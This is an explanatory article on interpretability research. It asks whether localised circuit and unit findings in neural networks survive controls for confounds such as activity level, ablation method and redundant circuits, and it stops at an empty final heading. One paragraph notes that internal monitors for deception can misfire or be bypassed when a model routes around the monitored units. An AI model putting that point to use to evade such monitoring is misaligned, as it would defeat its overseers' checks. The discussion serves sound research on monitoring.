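# Do localised circuit findings in neural networks survive controls for confounds?

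## What does it mean to say where a network does something?

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, to improve the outputs. Engineers do not assign functions to parts of the network. Interpretability, a branch of AI research, tries to work out afterwards how a trained network produces its outputs. Much of this research produces localisation claims, which state that a specific set of units performs a specific function. A unit is any part of the network that a researcher can single out and alter. For example, a localisation claim might be that certain neurons handle French, or that a few components retrieve the capitals of countries.

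Neurologists reason similarly when they infer a brain region's role from the abilities patients lose after a stroke. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that causal evidence from human brains depends on natural injuries or coarse magnetic stimulation. Interpretability research is easier in this respect, because anyone with a network's weights can switch off a chosen part, measure what changes, and switch it on again.

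### The parts of a transformer

Most localisation claims about language models concern the transformer, the architecture nearly all of them use. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and everything the earlier layers added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

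Attention heads and MLP blocks do the reading and writing. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions (it "attends" to those with high weights), then copies a transformed version of the information there. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It expands the stream into a larger set of numbers, typically four times as many, applies a non-linear function to each, and projects the result back down. Each number in the expanded set is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation.

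Mixture-of-experts models replace a layer's single MLP block with several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The name can lead readers to think that each expert specialises in a different subject.

A localisation claim can name units at any of these levels, and some levels have far more units than others. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) each have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

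### Circuits, and one circuit in particular

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave the word "circuit" its present use while studying networks that classify images. They defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, consisting of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. For example, they found that neurons responding to curves take their input mainly from earlier neurons that respond to lines and simpler curves. Work on transformers also treats circuits as subgraphs, but of a graph with different nodes. Every component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, where it can reach any later component. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, with edges from each node to all later ones. A circuit is a small part of this graph, usually no more than 5%, that is responsible for one behaviour.

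The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which analyses how GPT-2 small performs one task, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, it gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the indirect object's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. Most of the results below use this margin, called the logit difference, as their score.

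A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 attention heads, of seven kinds, carry out roughly this procedure. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and record where the repetition is. Induction heads supply the same information less directly. They depend on previous token heads, which copy information about each token to the next position, so that an induction head at the second "John" can find the word that followed the first. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information to make later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads, which attend to names and copy them to the output, then copy "Mary".

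The remaining two kinds of head fit the procedure less well. Negative name mover heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues could only speculate that this hedges the model's predictions and so avoids large errors in training. Backup name mover heads don't normally move the name, but take over when an experimenter disables the regular name movers.

The support for these descriptions varies, and for the three name movers it is rather good. These heads place an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, and when Wang and colleagues fed names directly through the heads' weights, the same name came out among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, as this account implies, repeating the indirect object should cause errors. Adding a sentence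 such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while the rate was 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the subject instead. Wang and colleagues list checks on the duplicate token and induction heads that they did not have time to run. The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks. Disabling any single block after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them together destroyed the behaviour, so the 26 heads depend on a good deal of the network outside the circuit.

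### Activation patching

The main tool behind such findings is activation patching, which replaces a unit's activation with the one it had on a different input. It takes three forward passes (runs of the model from input to output).

In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the normal sentence about Mary and John and records the logit difference. In the corrupted run, the researcher gives it a sentence with the crucial information altered, for example with three unrelated names, and saves every activation. In the patched run, the model gets the clean sentence again, but the researcher replaces the activation of one unit, perhaps a single head, with its saved value from the corrupted run. Everything downstream of that head is then recomputed. If the logit difference collapses, the head carried information about the names that the answer depends on. Wang and colleagues used a refinement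 called path patching, which lets the altered value reach only a chosen target. This let them work backwards from the output, finding the heads that feed it directly, then the heads that feed those, and so on.

A patching result is always about the difference between two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre identifies the units that process the landmark. Patching from the same prompt in Italian identifies the units that register the language, and may miss the ones that recall the fact.

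What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Putting corrupted values into a clean run ("noising") tests whether a unit is necessary for the behaviour, while putting clean values into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether the unit is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because an early head carries "Nobel" over to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising reveals both units, but denoising reveals only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already contains the head's contribution. Denoising works better when parts are redundant. If either of two heads can do the job, noising one of them changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the head plays no role.

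Patching is closely related to ablation, the general term for switching a unit off. Researchers do this in three common ways:

- Zero ablation sets the unit's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over some reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value the unit took on another input, and so amounts to patching from a corrupted run.

The three methods can give different results for the same unit. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation for their validation tests, averaging over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name repeats but keeps the information that a name belongs in that position.

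Patching by hand is slow, and automated methods now do most of the searching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which works from the output back to the input. It patches one edge at a time with its corrupted value and permanently removes the edge if the model's predictions shift by less than a set threshold. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) presents edge attribution patching, which scores every edge by multiplying the change in its activation between the two inputs by the gradient of the task score, then keeps the highest-scoring edges.

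ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every edge it tests. On a task where GPT-2 small must name a year later than a given one, ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. Computing attribution scores for all edges together takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but the scores are estimates, and sometimes poor ones. Syed and colleagues found that they correlated only weakly with real patching effects in a small model (R² = 0.27), even though the method recovered known circuits better than ACDC overall. Computational demands still limit which models researchers can study. Hanna and colleagues chose models of 2 to 8 billion parameters because these were the largest that their circuit-finding methods could handle.

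### What a circuit has to show

After a search finds a circuit, researchers test it against several standards. A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Neither property implies the other. For example, if a model has two parallel circuits for the same task, each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

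Faithfulness puts a number on sufficiency. It measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains when only the circuit is left working. In the form that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) adopt in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, the formula is:

faithfulness = (circuit score − empty-circuit score) / (full-model score − empty-circuit score)

The empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the empty circuit 0.5, and the circuit alone 3.3. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, meaning the circuit recovers 80% of the gap between the empty circuit and the full model. If the empty circuit had scored 3.0, the same 3.3 would give a faithfulness of only 0.3, because most of the score would have survived without the circuit. Values above 1 are possible, and suggest that the circuit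 leaves out parts that work against the task, as the negative name movers do. This is one reason the word "faithfulness" causes confusion. Mueller and colleagues observe that some researchers use it to look for circuits that perform well, and others to look for circuits that match the model, including its faults.

Wang and colleagues used a plainer measure, the difference between the two scores. Their circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, and so kept 87% of its performance. But a cut-down version, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1. On this measure alone the less complete circuit looks at least as good, which is why they added a test of completeness: remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and see whether the two still behave alike. For heads removed at random, or one kind at a time, they mostly did. For sets that an algorithm had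 picked to make the test as hard as possible, the gap reached 3.09, nearly the whole of the original score. The name movers also fare badly as a test of necessity. With all three disabled, the logit difference fell by just 5%, since the backup heads stepped in. (Whether the circuit as a whole does better than a random one of the same size is a separate matter, which Wang and colleagues did not test.)

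All of this can hold for a circuit that has little to do with the task. Specificity is the further requirement that removing a circuit should reduce performance on its own task more than on other tasks. Li and Subramani measure it by holding the task fixed and changing the circuit. Their specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when they remove its own circuit, minus the average drop when they remove the circuits of other tasks. In a hypothetical case, if accuracy at addition fell by 40 points without the addition circuit and by an average of 38 points without the circuits for unrelated tasks, the gap would be 2 points, and it would be odd to call the addition circuit the place where the model adds.

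This sort of error matters most to people who want to act on localisation claims. In model editing, an engineer changes the weights where a fact or an unwanted behaviour is supposedly located, hoping to leave the rest of the model intact. The edit will damage other tasks if they depend on the same site, and the behaviour may survive if backup units exist. Monitoring a model's internals carries a similar risk. A developer might attach an alarm to units that appear to be active whenever the model deceives its user. The alarm will go off at the wrong times if those units respond to something that merely tends to accompany deception. If the model can reach the same output through other units, inactivity in the monitored ones is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

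### Other explanations for the same result

A confound is a factor that varies along with the one under study and could produce the same result by itself. Five confounds in particular threaten localisation claims.

Activity level is how strongly or how often a unit is active, whatever the input is about. Hanna and colleagues note that some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a method that selects units by differences in activation is prone to pick them for that reason alone. A neuron can also be highly active on text in one language without the model's predictions in that language depending on it, according to the preprint *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026).

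General damage is the harm caused by removing any set of units of a given size. A network missing a tenth of its components will usually perform worse at most tasks, so a drop in accuracy on one task means little until it is compared with the drop from removing a similar set of units not thought to be involved in that task.

The method used to remove a unit can itself lower performance. Later layers have adapted to the values the unit normally produces, and zero may not be one of them. A drop in performance after zero ablation may therefore come from losing the unit's information or from giving later layers a value they did not receive during training.

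A component can be necessary for a task without being specific to it, so a test of necessity can be misleading about where a network does that task. If a component does early processing that every prompt requires, removing it will ruin indirect object identification, arithmetic and everything else.

The last confound is that a task may have several equally good circuits. A search algorithm returns one subgraph, which people naturally call *the* circuit for the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept a copying task fixed, varied only how common the words in the prompts were, and obtained circuits that had different edges but were largely interchangeable. From the edges alone, a reader would have concluded that the circuits were different mechanisms.

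## How can a highly active unit be mistaken for a specialised one?

In many localisation studies, a researcher runs the network on two kinds of input, one that requires the function of interest and one that doesn't, and selects the units whose activations differ most. The researcher then ablates those units to see whether performance falls. A unit with large activations on every input is more likely to be selected, and ablating it is more likely to lower performance, even if it isn't specialised for that function.

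A neuron with large activations can pass selection, ablation and a random control without having any special function. Suppose one neuron has activations of about 1 and another has activations of about 20, and both rise by 5% when the input changes from lists of non-words to sentences. The first rises by 0.05 and the second by 1, so a researcher who ranks neurons by absolute change will put the second well ahead, although it is no more sensitive to sentences than the first. Ablation then seems to confirm the choice, because setting the second neuron to zero removes a value of 20 that later layers have adapted to, while setting the first to zero removes only 1. A comparison with randomly chosen units doesn't expose the mistake, because most units have small activations, so a random set contains few large ones and ablating it does little harm.

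### Raw differences and t-statistics

Researchers can remove part of this advantage by dividing each unit's difference by a measure of how much the unit normally varies. In an invented example, a researcher records two units while a model reads 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. The loud unit averages 100 on sentences and 97 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 30 within each set. The quiet unit averages 2 on sentences and 1 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1.

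Mean activation differs between sentences and non-words by 3 for the highly active unit and by 1 for the less active unit, so a researcher who compares raw differences selects the highly active one. But its difference is only a tenth of its standard deviation, and its values on sentences and non-words overlap almost completely. The less active unit's difference is as large as its standard deviation.

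Welch's t-statistic takes this variation into account:

t = (mean on sentences − mean on non-words) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the unit's standard deviations in the two sets, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. For the loud unit, t = 3 / √(900/240 + 900/240) = 3 / 2.74, or about 1.1. For the quiet unit, t = 1 / √(1/240 + 1/240) = 1 / 0.091, or about 11, so the quiet unit now ranks higher. More generally, multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 would multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by 20 and leave t unchanged, so large activations alone no longer help a unit to be selected.

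Now suppose that the loud unit is steadier, with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 30.

| | Mean on sentences | Mean on non-words | Standard deviation | Raw difference | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud unit | 100 | 97 | 30 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Quiet unit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Loud unit, if steadier | 100 | 97 | 3 | 3 | 11 |

The steadier loud unit has the same t-statistic as the quiet one, and this is statistically correct because it really is slightly more active on sentences. But setting the unit to zero removes its full activation of 100, of which only 3 relates to the difference between sentences and non-words. Replacing the activation with its average over both sets, 98.5, would change it by only 1.5. The t-statistic therefore corrects the selection step but not the ablation step.

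A high t is also weak evidence that a unit is important. A difference of a fifth of a standard deviation gives a t of 2.2 with 240 examples in each set and 6.9 with 2,400. A high t means that the difference is reliable, but the difference may still be small and the model may not use it.

### Sentences against non-words

The best-known study of this type borrows its method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find the human language network with a procedure called a contrast localiser. They scan people reading sentences and lists of non-words, then mark the regions that are more active for the sentences. Evidence from patients supports the result, since people with damage confined to these regions have serious trouble with language but can largely still do arithmetic and reason.

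In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same contrast to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, like "lut" and "umly", and recorded the activations at the last token. They treated each number in the residual stream after each transformer block as a unit. A version of Llama 3 with 32 blocks and a stream of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units, so the top 1% contains about 1,300.

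They ranked these units by the t-value from Welch's test and selected those with the highest positive values. Their description of the selected units as those that "maximize the difference in activation magnitude" sounds like a raw difference in means. The outlier objection below depends on which measure they used.

They then set the selected units to zero in ten models of up to 13 billion parameters. As a control, they did the same with three random sets of equal size drawn from each model's remaining units. Removing the top 0.125%, or about 160 units in the Llama example, clearly lowered performance on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which test knowledge of grammar, and on GLUE, which tests language understanding more broadly. The average effect size (Cohen's d, a difference expressed in standard deviations) was 0.8 for the selected units and 0.1 for the random ones. When asked to continue "The quick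 brown fox" with the top 1% of its language units removed, Mistral 7B repeated the word "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing as many random units.

The selected units also behaved consistently on material that was not used to select them. They were most active on ordinary sentences and less active on scrambled sentences, arithmetic and computer code. Random units showed a different pattern. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used a small share of a model's units to predict recordings from the human language network, the selected units did better than random ones.

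Two other localisers from neuroscience did less well. One contrasts hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, which in people picks out the multiple demand network, a set of regions that become more active as a task gets harder. The other targets theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. It contrasts ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map, which also misrepresents the world but involves nobody's mind. After removing the top 1% of units from each of ten models, AlKhamissi and colleagues found the expected pattern for reasoning in three models and for theory of mind in four.

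The language result is by far the strongest of the three because it appeared in every model tested. It is less clear whether the units are specialised for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units cannot understand its input, and so fails at any task presented in words. Patients with damage to the language network keep their other abilities, but these models lose every ability that anyone could test. The same would happen if the models needed the units to function at all, and not for language in particular.

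Within GLUE, scores for judging a sentence's acceptability and sentiment fell far more than scores on two inference tests. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tests may rely on other units, which would be evidence of some selectivity. But the losses could also be uneven if the intact models were already closer to chance on the inference tests, because those scores would have had less room to fall.

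### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues think that outlier neurons, the few with far larger activations than the rest of their layer, could explain the language result. Even quantising these neurons, which means storing their values less precisely, severely damages a model's performance, and setting them to zero is a much more drastic change. If the localiser selected outliers, ablating the selected units would ruin the model's language along with everything else. Ablating random units would seem harmless because they would include hardly any outliers.

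A highly active unit could be mistaken for a specialised one if removing it also disturbs the other units. Before a block reads the residual stream, current models rescale it by dividing every number by a measure of their typical size. Suppose that ten of the 4,096 numbers, or units, are 20 times as large as the rest. Those ten account for about half of the sum of squares used to calculate the divisor. When an experimenter sets them to zero, the divisor shrinks, and each of the other 4,086 numbers reaches the next block about 1.4 times as large as before. If the same ten positions are outliers after each of the 32 blocks, the model has 320 outlier units. A random 1% of all units would include about three of them, while a localiser could in principle select all 320.

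AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by t-values, which weakens the first half of this argument, that the localiser selected outliers because of their size. A unit's size increases its raw difference in means but cancels out of its t-value, so an outlier would be selected only if its activity differed reliably between sentences and non-words. Even a small difference can be reliable, as with the steadier loud unit in the example, which differs by only 3%. Setting such a unit to zero would do far more damage than its sensitivity to language would suggest. The choice of score doesn't affect the second half of the argument, which is about setting outliers to zero.

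Hanna and colleagues base the objection on earlier research into outliers rather than an inspection of the units in question, so it is a possible explanation but not a demonstrated one. Checking it would take little work: list the selected units with their average activations, or repeat the ablation on random units with equally large activations. AlKhamissi and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply, though two of them later co-authored a sceptical test of contrast localisers, described below.

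The choice of score can change which units look specialised, according to independent evidence from *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, which examines neurons selective for Chinese or English. When the ranking used gradient-based attribution scores, ablating the Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. When the ranking used activation size alone, this held in only seven of nine models, and the effect of the English-selective neurons became significant in seven of the nine. The only conclusion that held under both rankings was that most models have some language-specific structure that researchers can locate, while the language that showed it more clearly depended on the score.

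Some language-specific neurons pass a control related to activation size. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) moved these neurons to their average value on other languages instead of to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations did about 1% as much damage. Like the t-statistic, this control adjusts for how much a neuron's activation varies but not for its absolute size.

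The number of ablated units also affects how specialised a set appears. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) examines grammatical agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject. Ablating the top 0.5% of units reduced performance on BLiMP by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. With the top 5%, the figures were 15.17% and 12.72%, because removing that many units was so harmful that it mattered little which ones were chosen. Testing only one number of units can therefore exaggerate or hide specialisation.

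### Reasoning and theory of mind under stronger controls

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) put the weaker localisers to a larger test. It used eleven language models and five vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models had between 3 and 90 billion parameters. The team included Martin Schrimpf, one of the senior researchers on the language-network study.

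The theory-of-mind localiser was again ten false-belief stories against ten false-photograph stories. For reasoning, they used 100 hard and 100 easy sums. The hard ones involved adding or subtracting numbers between 100 and 200, and the easy ones numbers between 1 and 20. They averaged each unit's activations over all the tokens of a prompt, computed Welch's t and ranked the units. Then they set 1% of the units to zero in one of three ways:

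- The top condition removed the units with the highest t-values.
- The bottom condition removed the units with the lowest t-values.
- The random condition removed units drawn from the whole model, and they repeated it 15 times for each model.

The theory of mind tests were three sets of questions about false beliefs: ToMi, which uses short stories; OpenToM, which uses more complex ones; and FanToM, which uses conversations that characters join and leave. The eleven language models also answered multiple-choice questions from MATH, a set of 4,914 problems in subjects such as algebra and geometry. The five vision-language models took MathVista and MMStar, two tests that combine images with reasoning.

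If the localisers work, removing the top units should do the most harm. It did not do significantly more harm than both controls on any of the six tests. On MATH, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing either the top units or random ones. Jamaa and colleagues then removed the units that the arithmetic localiser had selected and gave the models the theory-of-mind questions. Accuracy fell further on all three sets than when they removed the theory-of-mind units. They concluded that their results did not separate units for reasoning from units for theory of mind.

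The result for the bottom units is less strange than it sounds, because these units may have been very active. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active during the task, but the ranking used signed t-values. Units with no preference have a t near zero and sit in the middle, while those at the very bottom were reliably more active on the easy sums than on the hard ones. The bottom units might well contribute to arithmetic, so they can't be treated as a control group of idle units. The comparison with random units doesn't have this problem and is stronger evidence against the localisers.

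There are reasons to be cautious about this result, though. Tests with only five vision-language models can detect only large differences. The main comparisons also pool all the models, which can hide an effect present in only a few, and the earlier study found effects in only three or four of its ten models. Jamaa and colleagues also scored answers differently. Their models had to generate the letter of the right option, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers. Jamaa and colleagues did not rerun the contrast between sentences and non-words, so their study does not change the earlier language result.

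They attribute the result to stimuli that were too narrow. Sums using only addition and subtraction cover a small part of reasoning, so they recommend including multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. For theory of mind, they suggest adding a second contrast from neuroscience, which compares 48 stories about physical or emotional pain with 48 versions without the pain, and keeping only the units that respond to both contrasts. They also note that they examined only the output of each block, and that the relevant computation may happen inside it.

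A small set of stimuli also causes a statistical problem. With ten stories on each side, about 1% of units will have a t above 2.5 by chance, even in a model where no unit has anything to do with beliefs. That is about 1,300 of 131,072 units, as many as the top 1% contains. A researcher who always takes the top 1% will therefore always get a set of "theory-of-mind units", which may be no better than a random draw.

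Removing the top-ranked units was far worse than removing random ones for language, but not for arithmetic or false beliefs. This counts against the objection that ranking by t-values reliably selects outliers whatever the contrast. The language result still has two possible explanations. The contrast between sentences and non-words may pick out units that matter for language, or outliers that happen to differ between those two inputs in particular.

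### Random damage and aphasia

Random units seem at first to do even better in a preprint on modelling aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the mistakes 278 stroke patients made when naming 175 pictures. They damaged LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model, one layer at a time by adding random noise to the weights of 10% to 100% of the layer's units. They sorted the model's answers into seven categories, such as correct answers, related words, invented words and no answer. A damaged model counted as a good match for a patient if at least six of its seven category totals were as close to the patient's as two tests of the same person usually are.

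In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues applied noise to randomly chosen units. As a check, they also applied it to the units whose activity varied most from picture to picture during naming. With 20 random seeds, these localised units gave a good match for 58.3% of patients and the random units for 59.4%. They concluded that the match depends on the layer, the amount of noise and the share of units damaged, but not on which units are damaged. They limit this conclusion to results averaged over all patients.

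Even with that limit, the test was weak. In half of the settings, the noise reached at least 60% of the layer. A random 60% of a layer includes, on average, 60% of the localised units, and at 100% the random and localised sets are identical. Sets that overlap this much can hardly have very different effects. The type of damage may matter as well. In a preliminary comparison with 81 patients, the number of good matches varied much more between random choices of units when Yang and colleagues set weights to zero than when they added noise (a coefficient of variation of 23.6% against 5.3%). They took this as a sign that some sets of units are critical and others redundant. The same variation would also be expected if most of the effect came from damaging a few outliers.

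### A larger set of stimuli

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to localisers. It examines whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as when recognising irony). The study addresses several of the weaknesses above.

The study used 1,400 stories instead of 20. It took four contrasts from brain-imaging studies and used GPT-5 to write 100 new items for each condition. In one contrast, the two conditions share the same story about a game and differ only in the final question, which asks either what a player believes or how much money the player has. Sharing the story rules out many differences in wording that could otherwise make a unit look selective.

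They also changed how they selected units. A unit had to show a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of units tested, and they kept at most 1% of a model's units. Some of their localisers used a stricter rule, under which a unit had to respond more strongly to every theory-of-mind condition than to every control condition. To check the selections, they localised units on 90% of the items and tested them on the rest, using ten different splits. The difference reappeared in five to ten of the splits, depending on the localiser, and the results were less stable under the stricter rule.

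They ablated the selected units in 20 models by setting them to zero. As a control, they ablated an equal number of units with t-values closest to zero. This is a better baseline than the bottom units Jamaa and colleagues used, because units with t-values near zero lack a preference. Ablating the selected units reduced accuracy on theory-of-mind tests by 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model (95% interval 0.14 to 0.35). This drop was 0.06 larger than the control's (interval 0.02 to 0.11). For pragmatic reasoning, the corresponding figures were 0.30 and 0.07. In both cases, only about a quarter of the drop was specific to the selected units, and ablating unselective units would have caused the rest.

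The extra harm was credible but small, and came mainly from three of the eight localisers, which used stories about false beliefs and economic games. The localiser built on communicative intent, which one would expect to matter most for pragmatic reasoning, showed no credible advantage over its control. Requiring units to respond across several contrasts, much as Jamaa and colleagues had proposed, did not credibly change the effect of ablation.

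Removing the units did not credibly lower accuracy on two tests of general language ability, which counts somewhat against the localisers having selected units the models need for everything. But the interval was wide, and the removal did not credibly harm pragmatic reasoning more than general language. It also hurt entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which object is where, about as much as it hurt theory of mind. A model has to track objects to answer a question about where someone wrongly believes an object is, so the localisers may have found units for following a story rather than for understanding minds.

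The control also did not account for activity level. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their control units the "least active", but a t-value near zero means only that a unit is about equally active in both conditions, or too variable for a difference to be detected. The first loud unit in the example has a low t even though it is highly active, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. The selected units may have been more or less active than the controls, and an extra effect as small as 0.06 could reflect that difference instead of a role in social reasoning.

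## Does a unit's activity predict how much the network depends on it?

A researcher can measure how active a unit is by running the model normally and recording the unit's activation, a. Averaging its size over many inputs and token positions gives the activity level:

activity = mean of |a|

To measure how much the network depends on the unit, the researcher has to remove it and see how much worse the predictions become:

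importance = mean of (loss without the unit − loss with the unit)

The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If removing a unit lowers p from 0.80 to 0.60, the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.51, so the unit's importance at that position is 0.29 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural).

Measuring importance exactly takes a separate run for every unit, so researchers often use attribution scores as a cheaper estimate:

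attribution = mean of |a × g|

The gradient g is the rate at which the loss changes as the unit's activation a changes. Removing the unit moves its activation from a to 0, a change of −a. If the loss changed at a constant rate, it would change by −a × g.

Activity leaves out the gradient, so it can rank units quite differently. The attribution estimate can also be wrong, as the last two of these invented units show:

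| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Estimated rise in loss | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large but little used | 20 | −0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Small but heavily used | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Has a backup | 5 | −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Model already certain | 5 | −0.001 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

A unit can be highly active but matter little because later layers give its output almost no weight. Outlier neurons are an exception, since setting their large values to zero can do damage whatever they are used for. A unit can also look important until someone removes it and another unit takes over. When the model is nearly certain of the right token, a small change in a unit's activation barely affects the loss, but removing the unit can still affect it. Average activity can also mislead, because a unit that is active on one token in a thousand has a low average even if the model can't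 predict that token without it.

Engineers compared these measures long before the current work on language models, to find out which parts of a network they could delete. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) ranked the units of image networks by several criteria and compared each ranking with how much the loss changed when each unit was removed. The ranking by activation multiplied by gradient matched the loss changes best, both within layers and across them.

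### Removing the least active neurons

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, ran a similar comparison on five language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. Their units were rows of weight matrices, each of which produces one number. Setting a row to zero fixes its number at zero. They ranked all of a model's rows together, removed the lowest-ranked ones and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

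They tested two attribution methods that are more elaborate than a single gradient. Integrated gradients adds up gradients while scaling the input from zero to its real value. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the output, dividing the credit for it among the units of each earlier layer. The other rankings used mean activation, weight size, Wanda (which combines weights and activations), and chance.

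| Perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked rows | Llama 3.1 8B, 10% | Llama 3.1 8B, 30% | Gemma 3 12B, 10% | Gemma 3 12B, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 10.6 | 10.6 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.3 | 97.8 | 57.1 | 135 |
| Relevance propagation | 219 | 830 | 36.3 | 514 |
| Mean activation | 8,689 | 139,874 | 19.0 | 188 million |
| Random | 40,100 | 762,286 | 204 | 3.2 billion |

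With 30% of rows removed, both attribution methods gave perplexities more than 45 times lower than mean activation and weight size did in all five models. But a model with a perplexity of 830 is hardly more useful than one with a perplexity of 139,874. On eight standard tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.1% intact, 29.2% after the cuts chosen by relevance propagation, and 29.9% after those chosen by mean activation. The results with 10% of rows removed are more informative, because the model still scored 58.4% with integrated gradients but only 27.7% with mean activation.

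Gemma is an exception at 10%. Removing its least active rows left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while removing the rows chosen by either attribution method raised it. Presumably the least active rows produced almost no output on any text. Very low activity can therefore be a good sign that a unit is dispensable, even where the rest of the activity ranking is a poor guide. By 15%, mean activation was doing worse than the attribution methods on Gemma too.

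More reproducible rankings weren't necessarily better at predicting how much the network depends on a unit. Eswar and colleagues computed each ranking from 8 samples of text and again from 128. For mean activation in Llama 3.1 8B, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.994, higher than for integrated gradients (0.965) or relevance propagation (0.913). Wanda's correlation was 0.9998, yet removing its lowest-ranked 30% raised perplexity to 360,083.

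The rankings by activity and by attribution were partly opposed, with correlations between −0.26 and −0.44 in the three models where Eswar and colleagues compared them. Much of this may come from differences between layers. As a control, they removed random rows, taking the same number from each layer as relevance propagation had. This gave a perplexity of 459 in Llama 3.1 8B and 649 in Qwen3 8B, lower than the 830 and 724 for the rows that relevance propagation chose. So relevance propagation worked because it took rows from the right layers, and its choice of rows within each layer added nothing. Integrated gradients did choose better rows than its own layer-matched control, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301 in Llama. Mean activation had no such control. It may fail mainly because it removes too many rows from layers the model depends on, in which case activity could still help predict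 which rows matter within a layer.

### When importance is hard to measure

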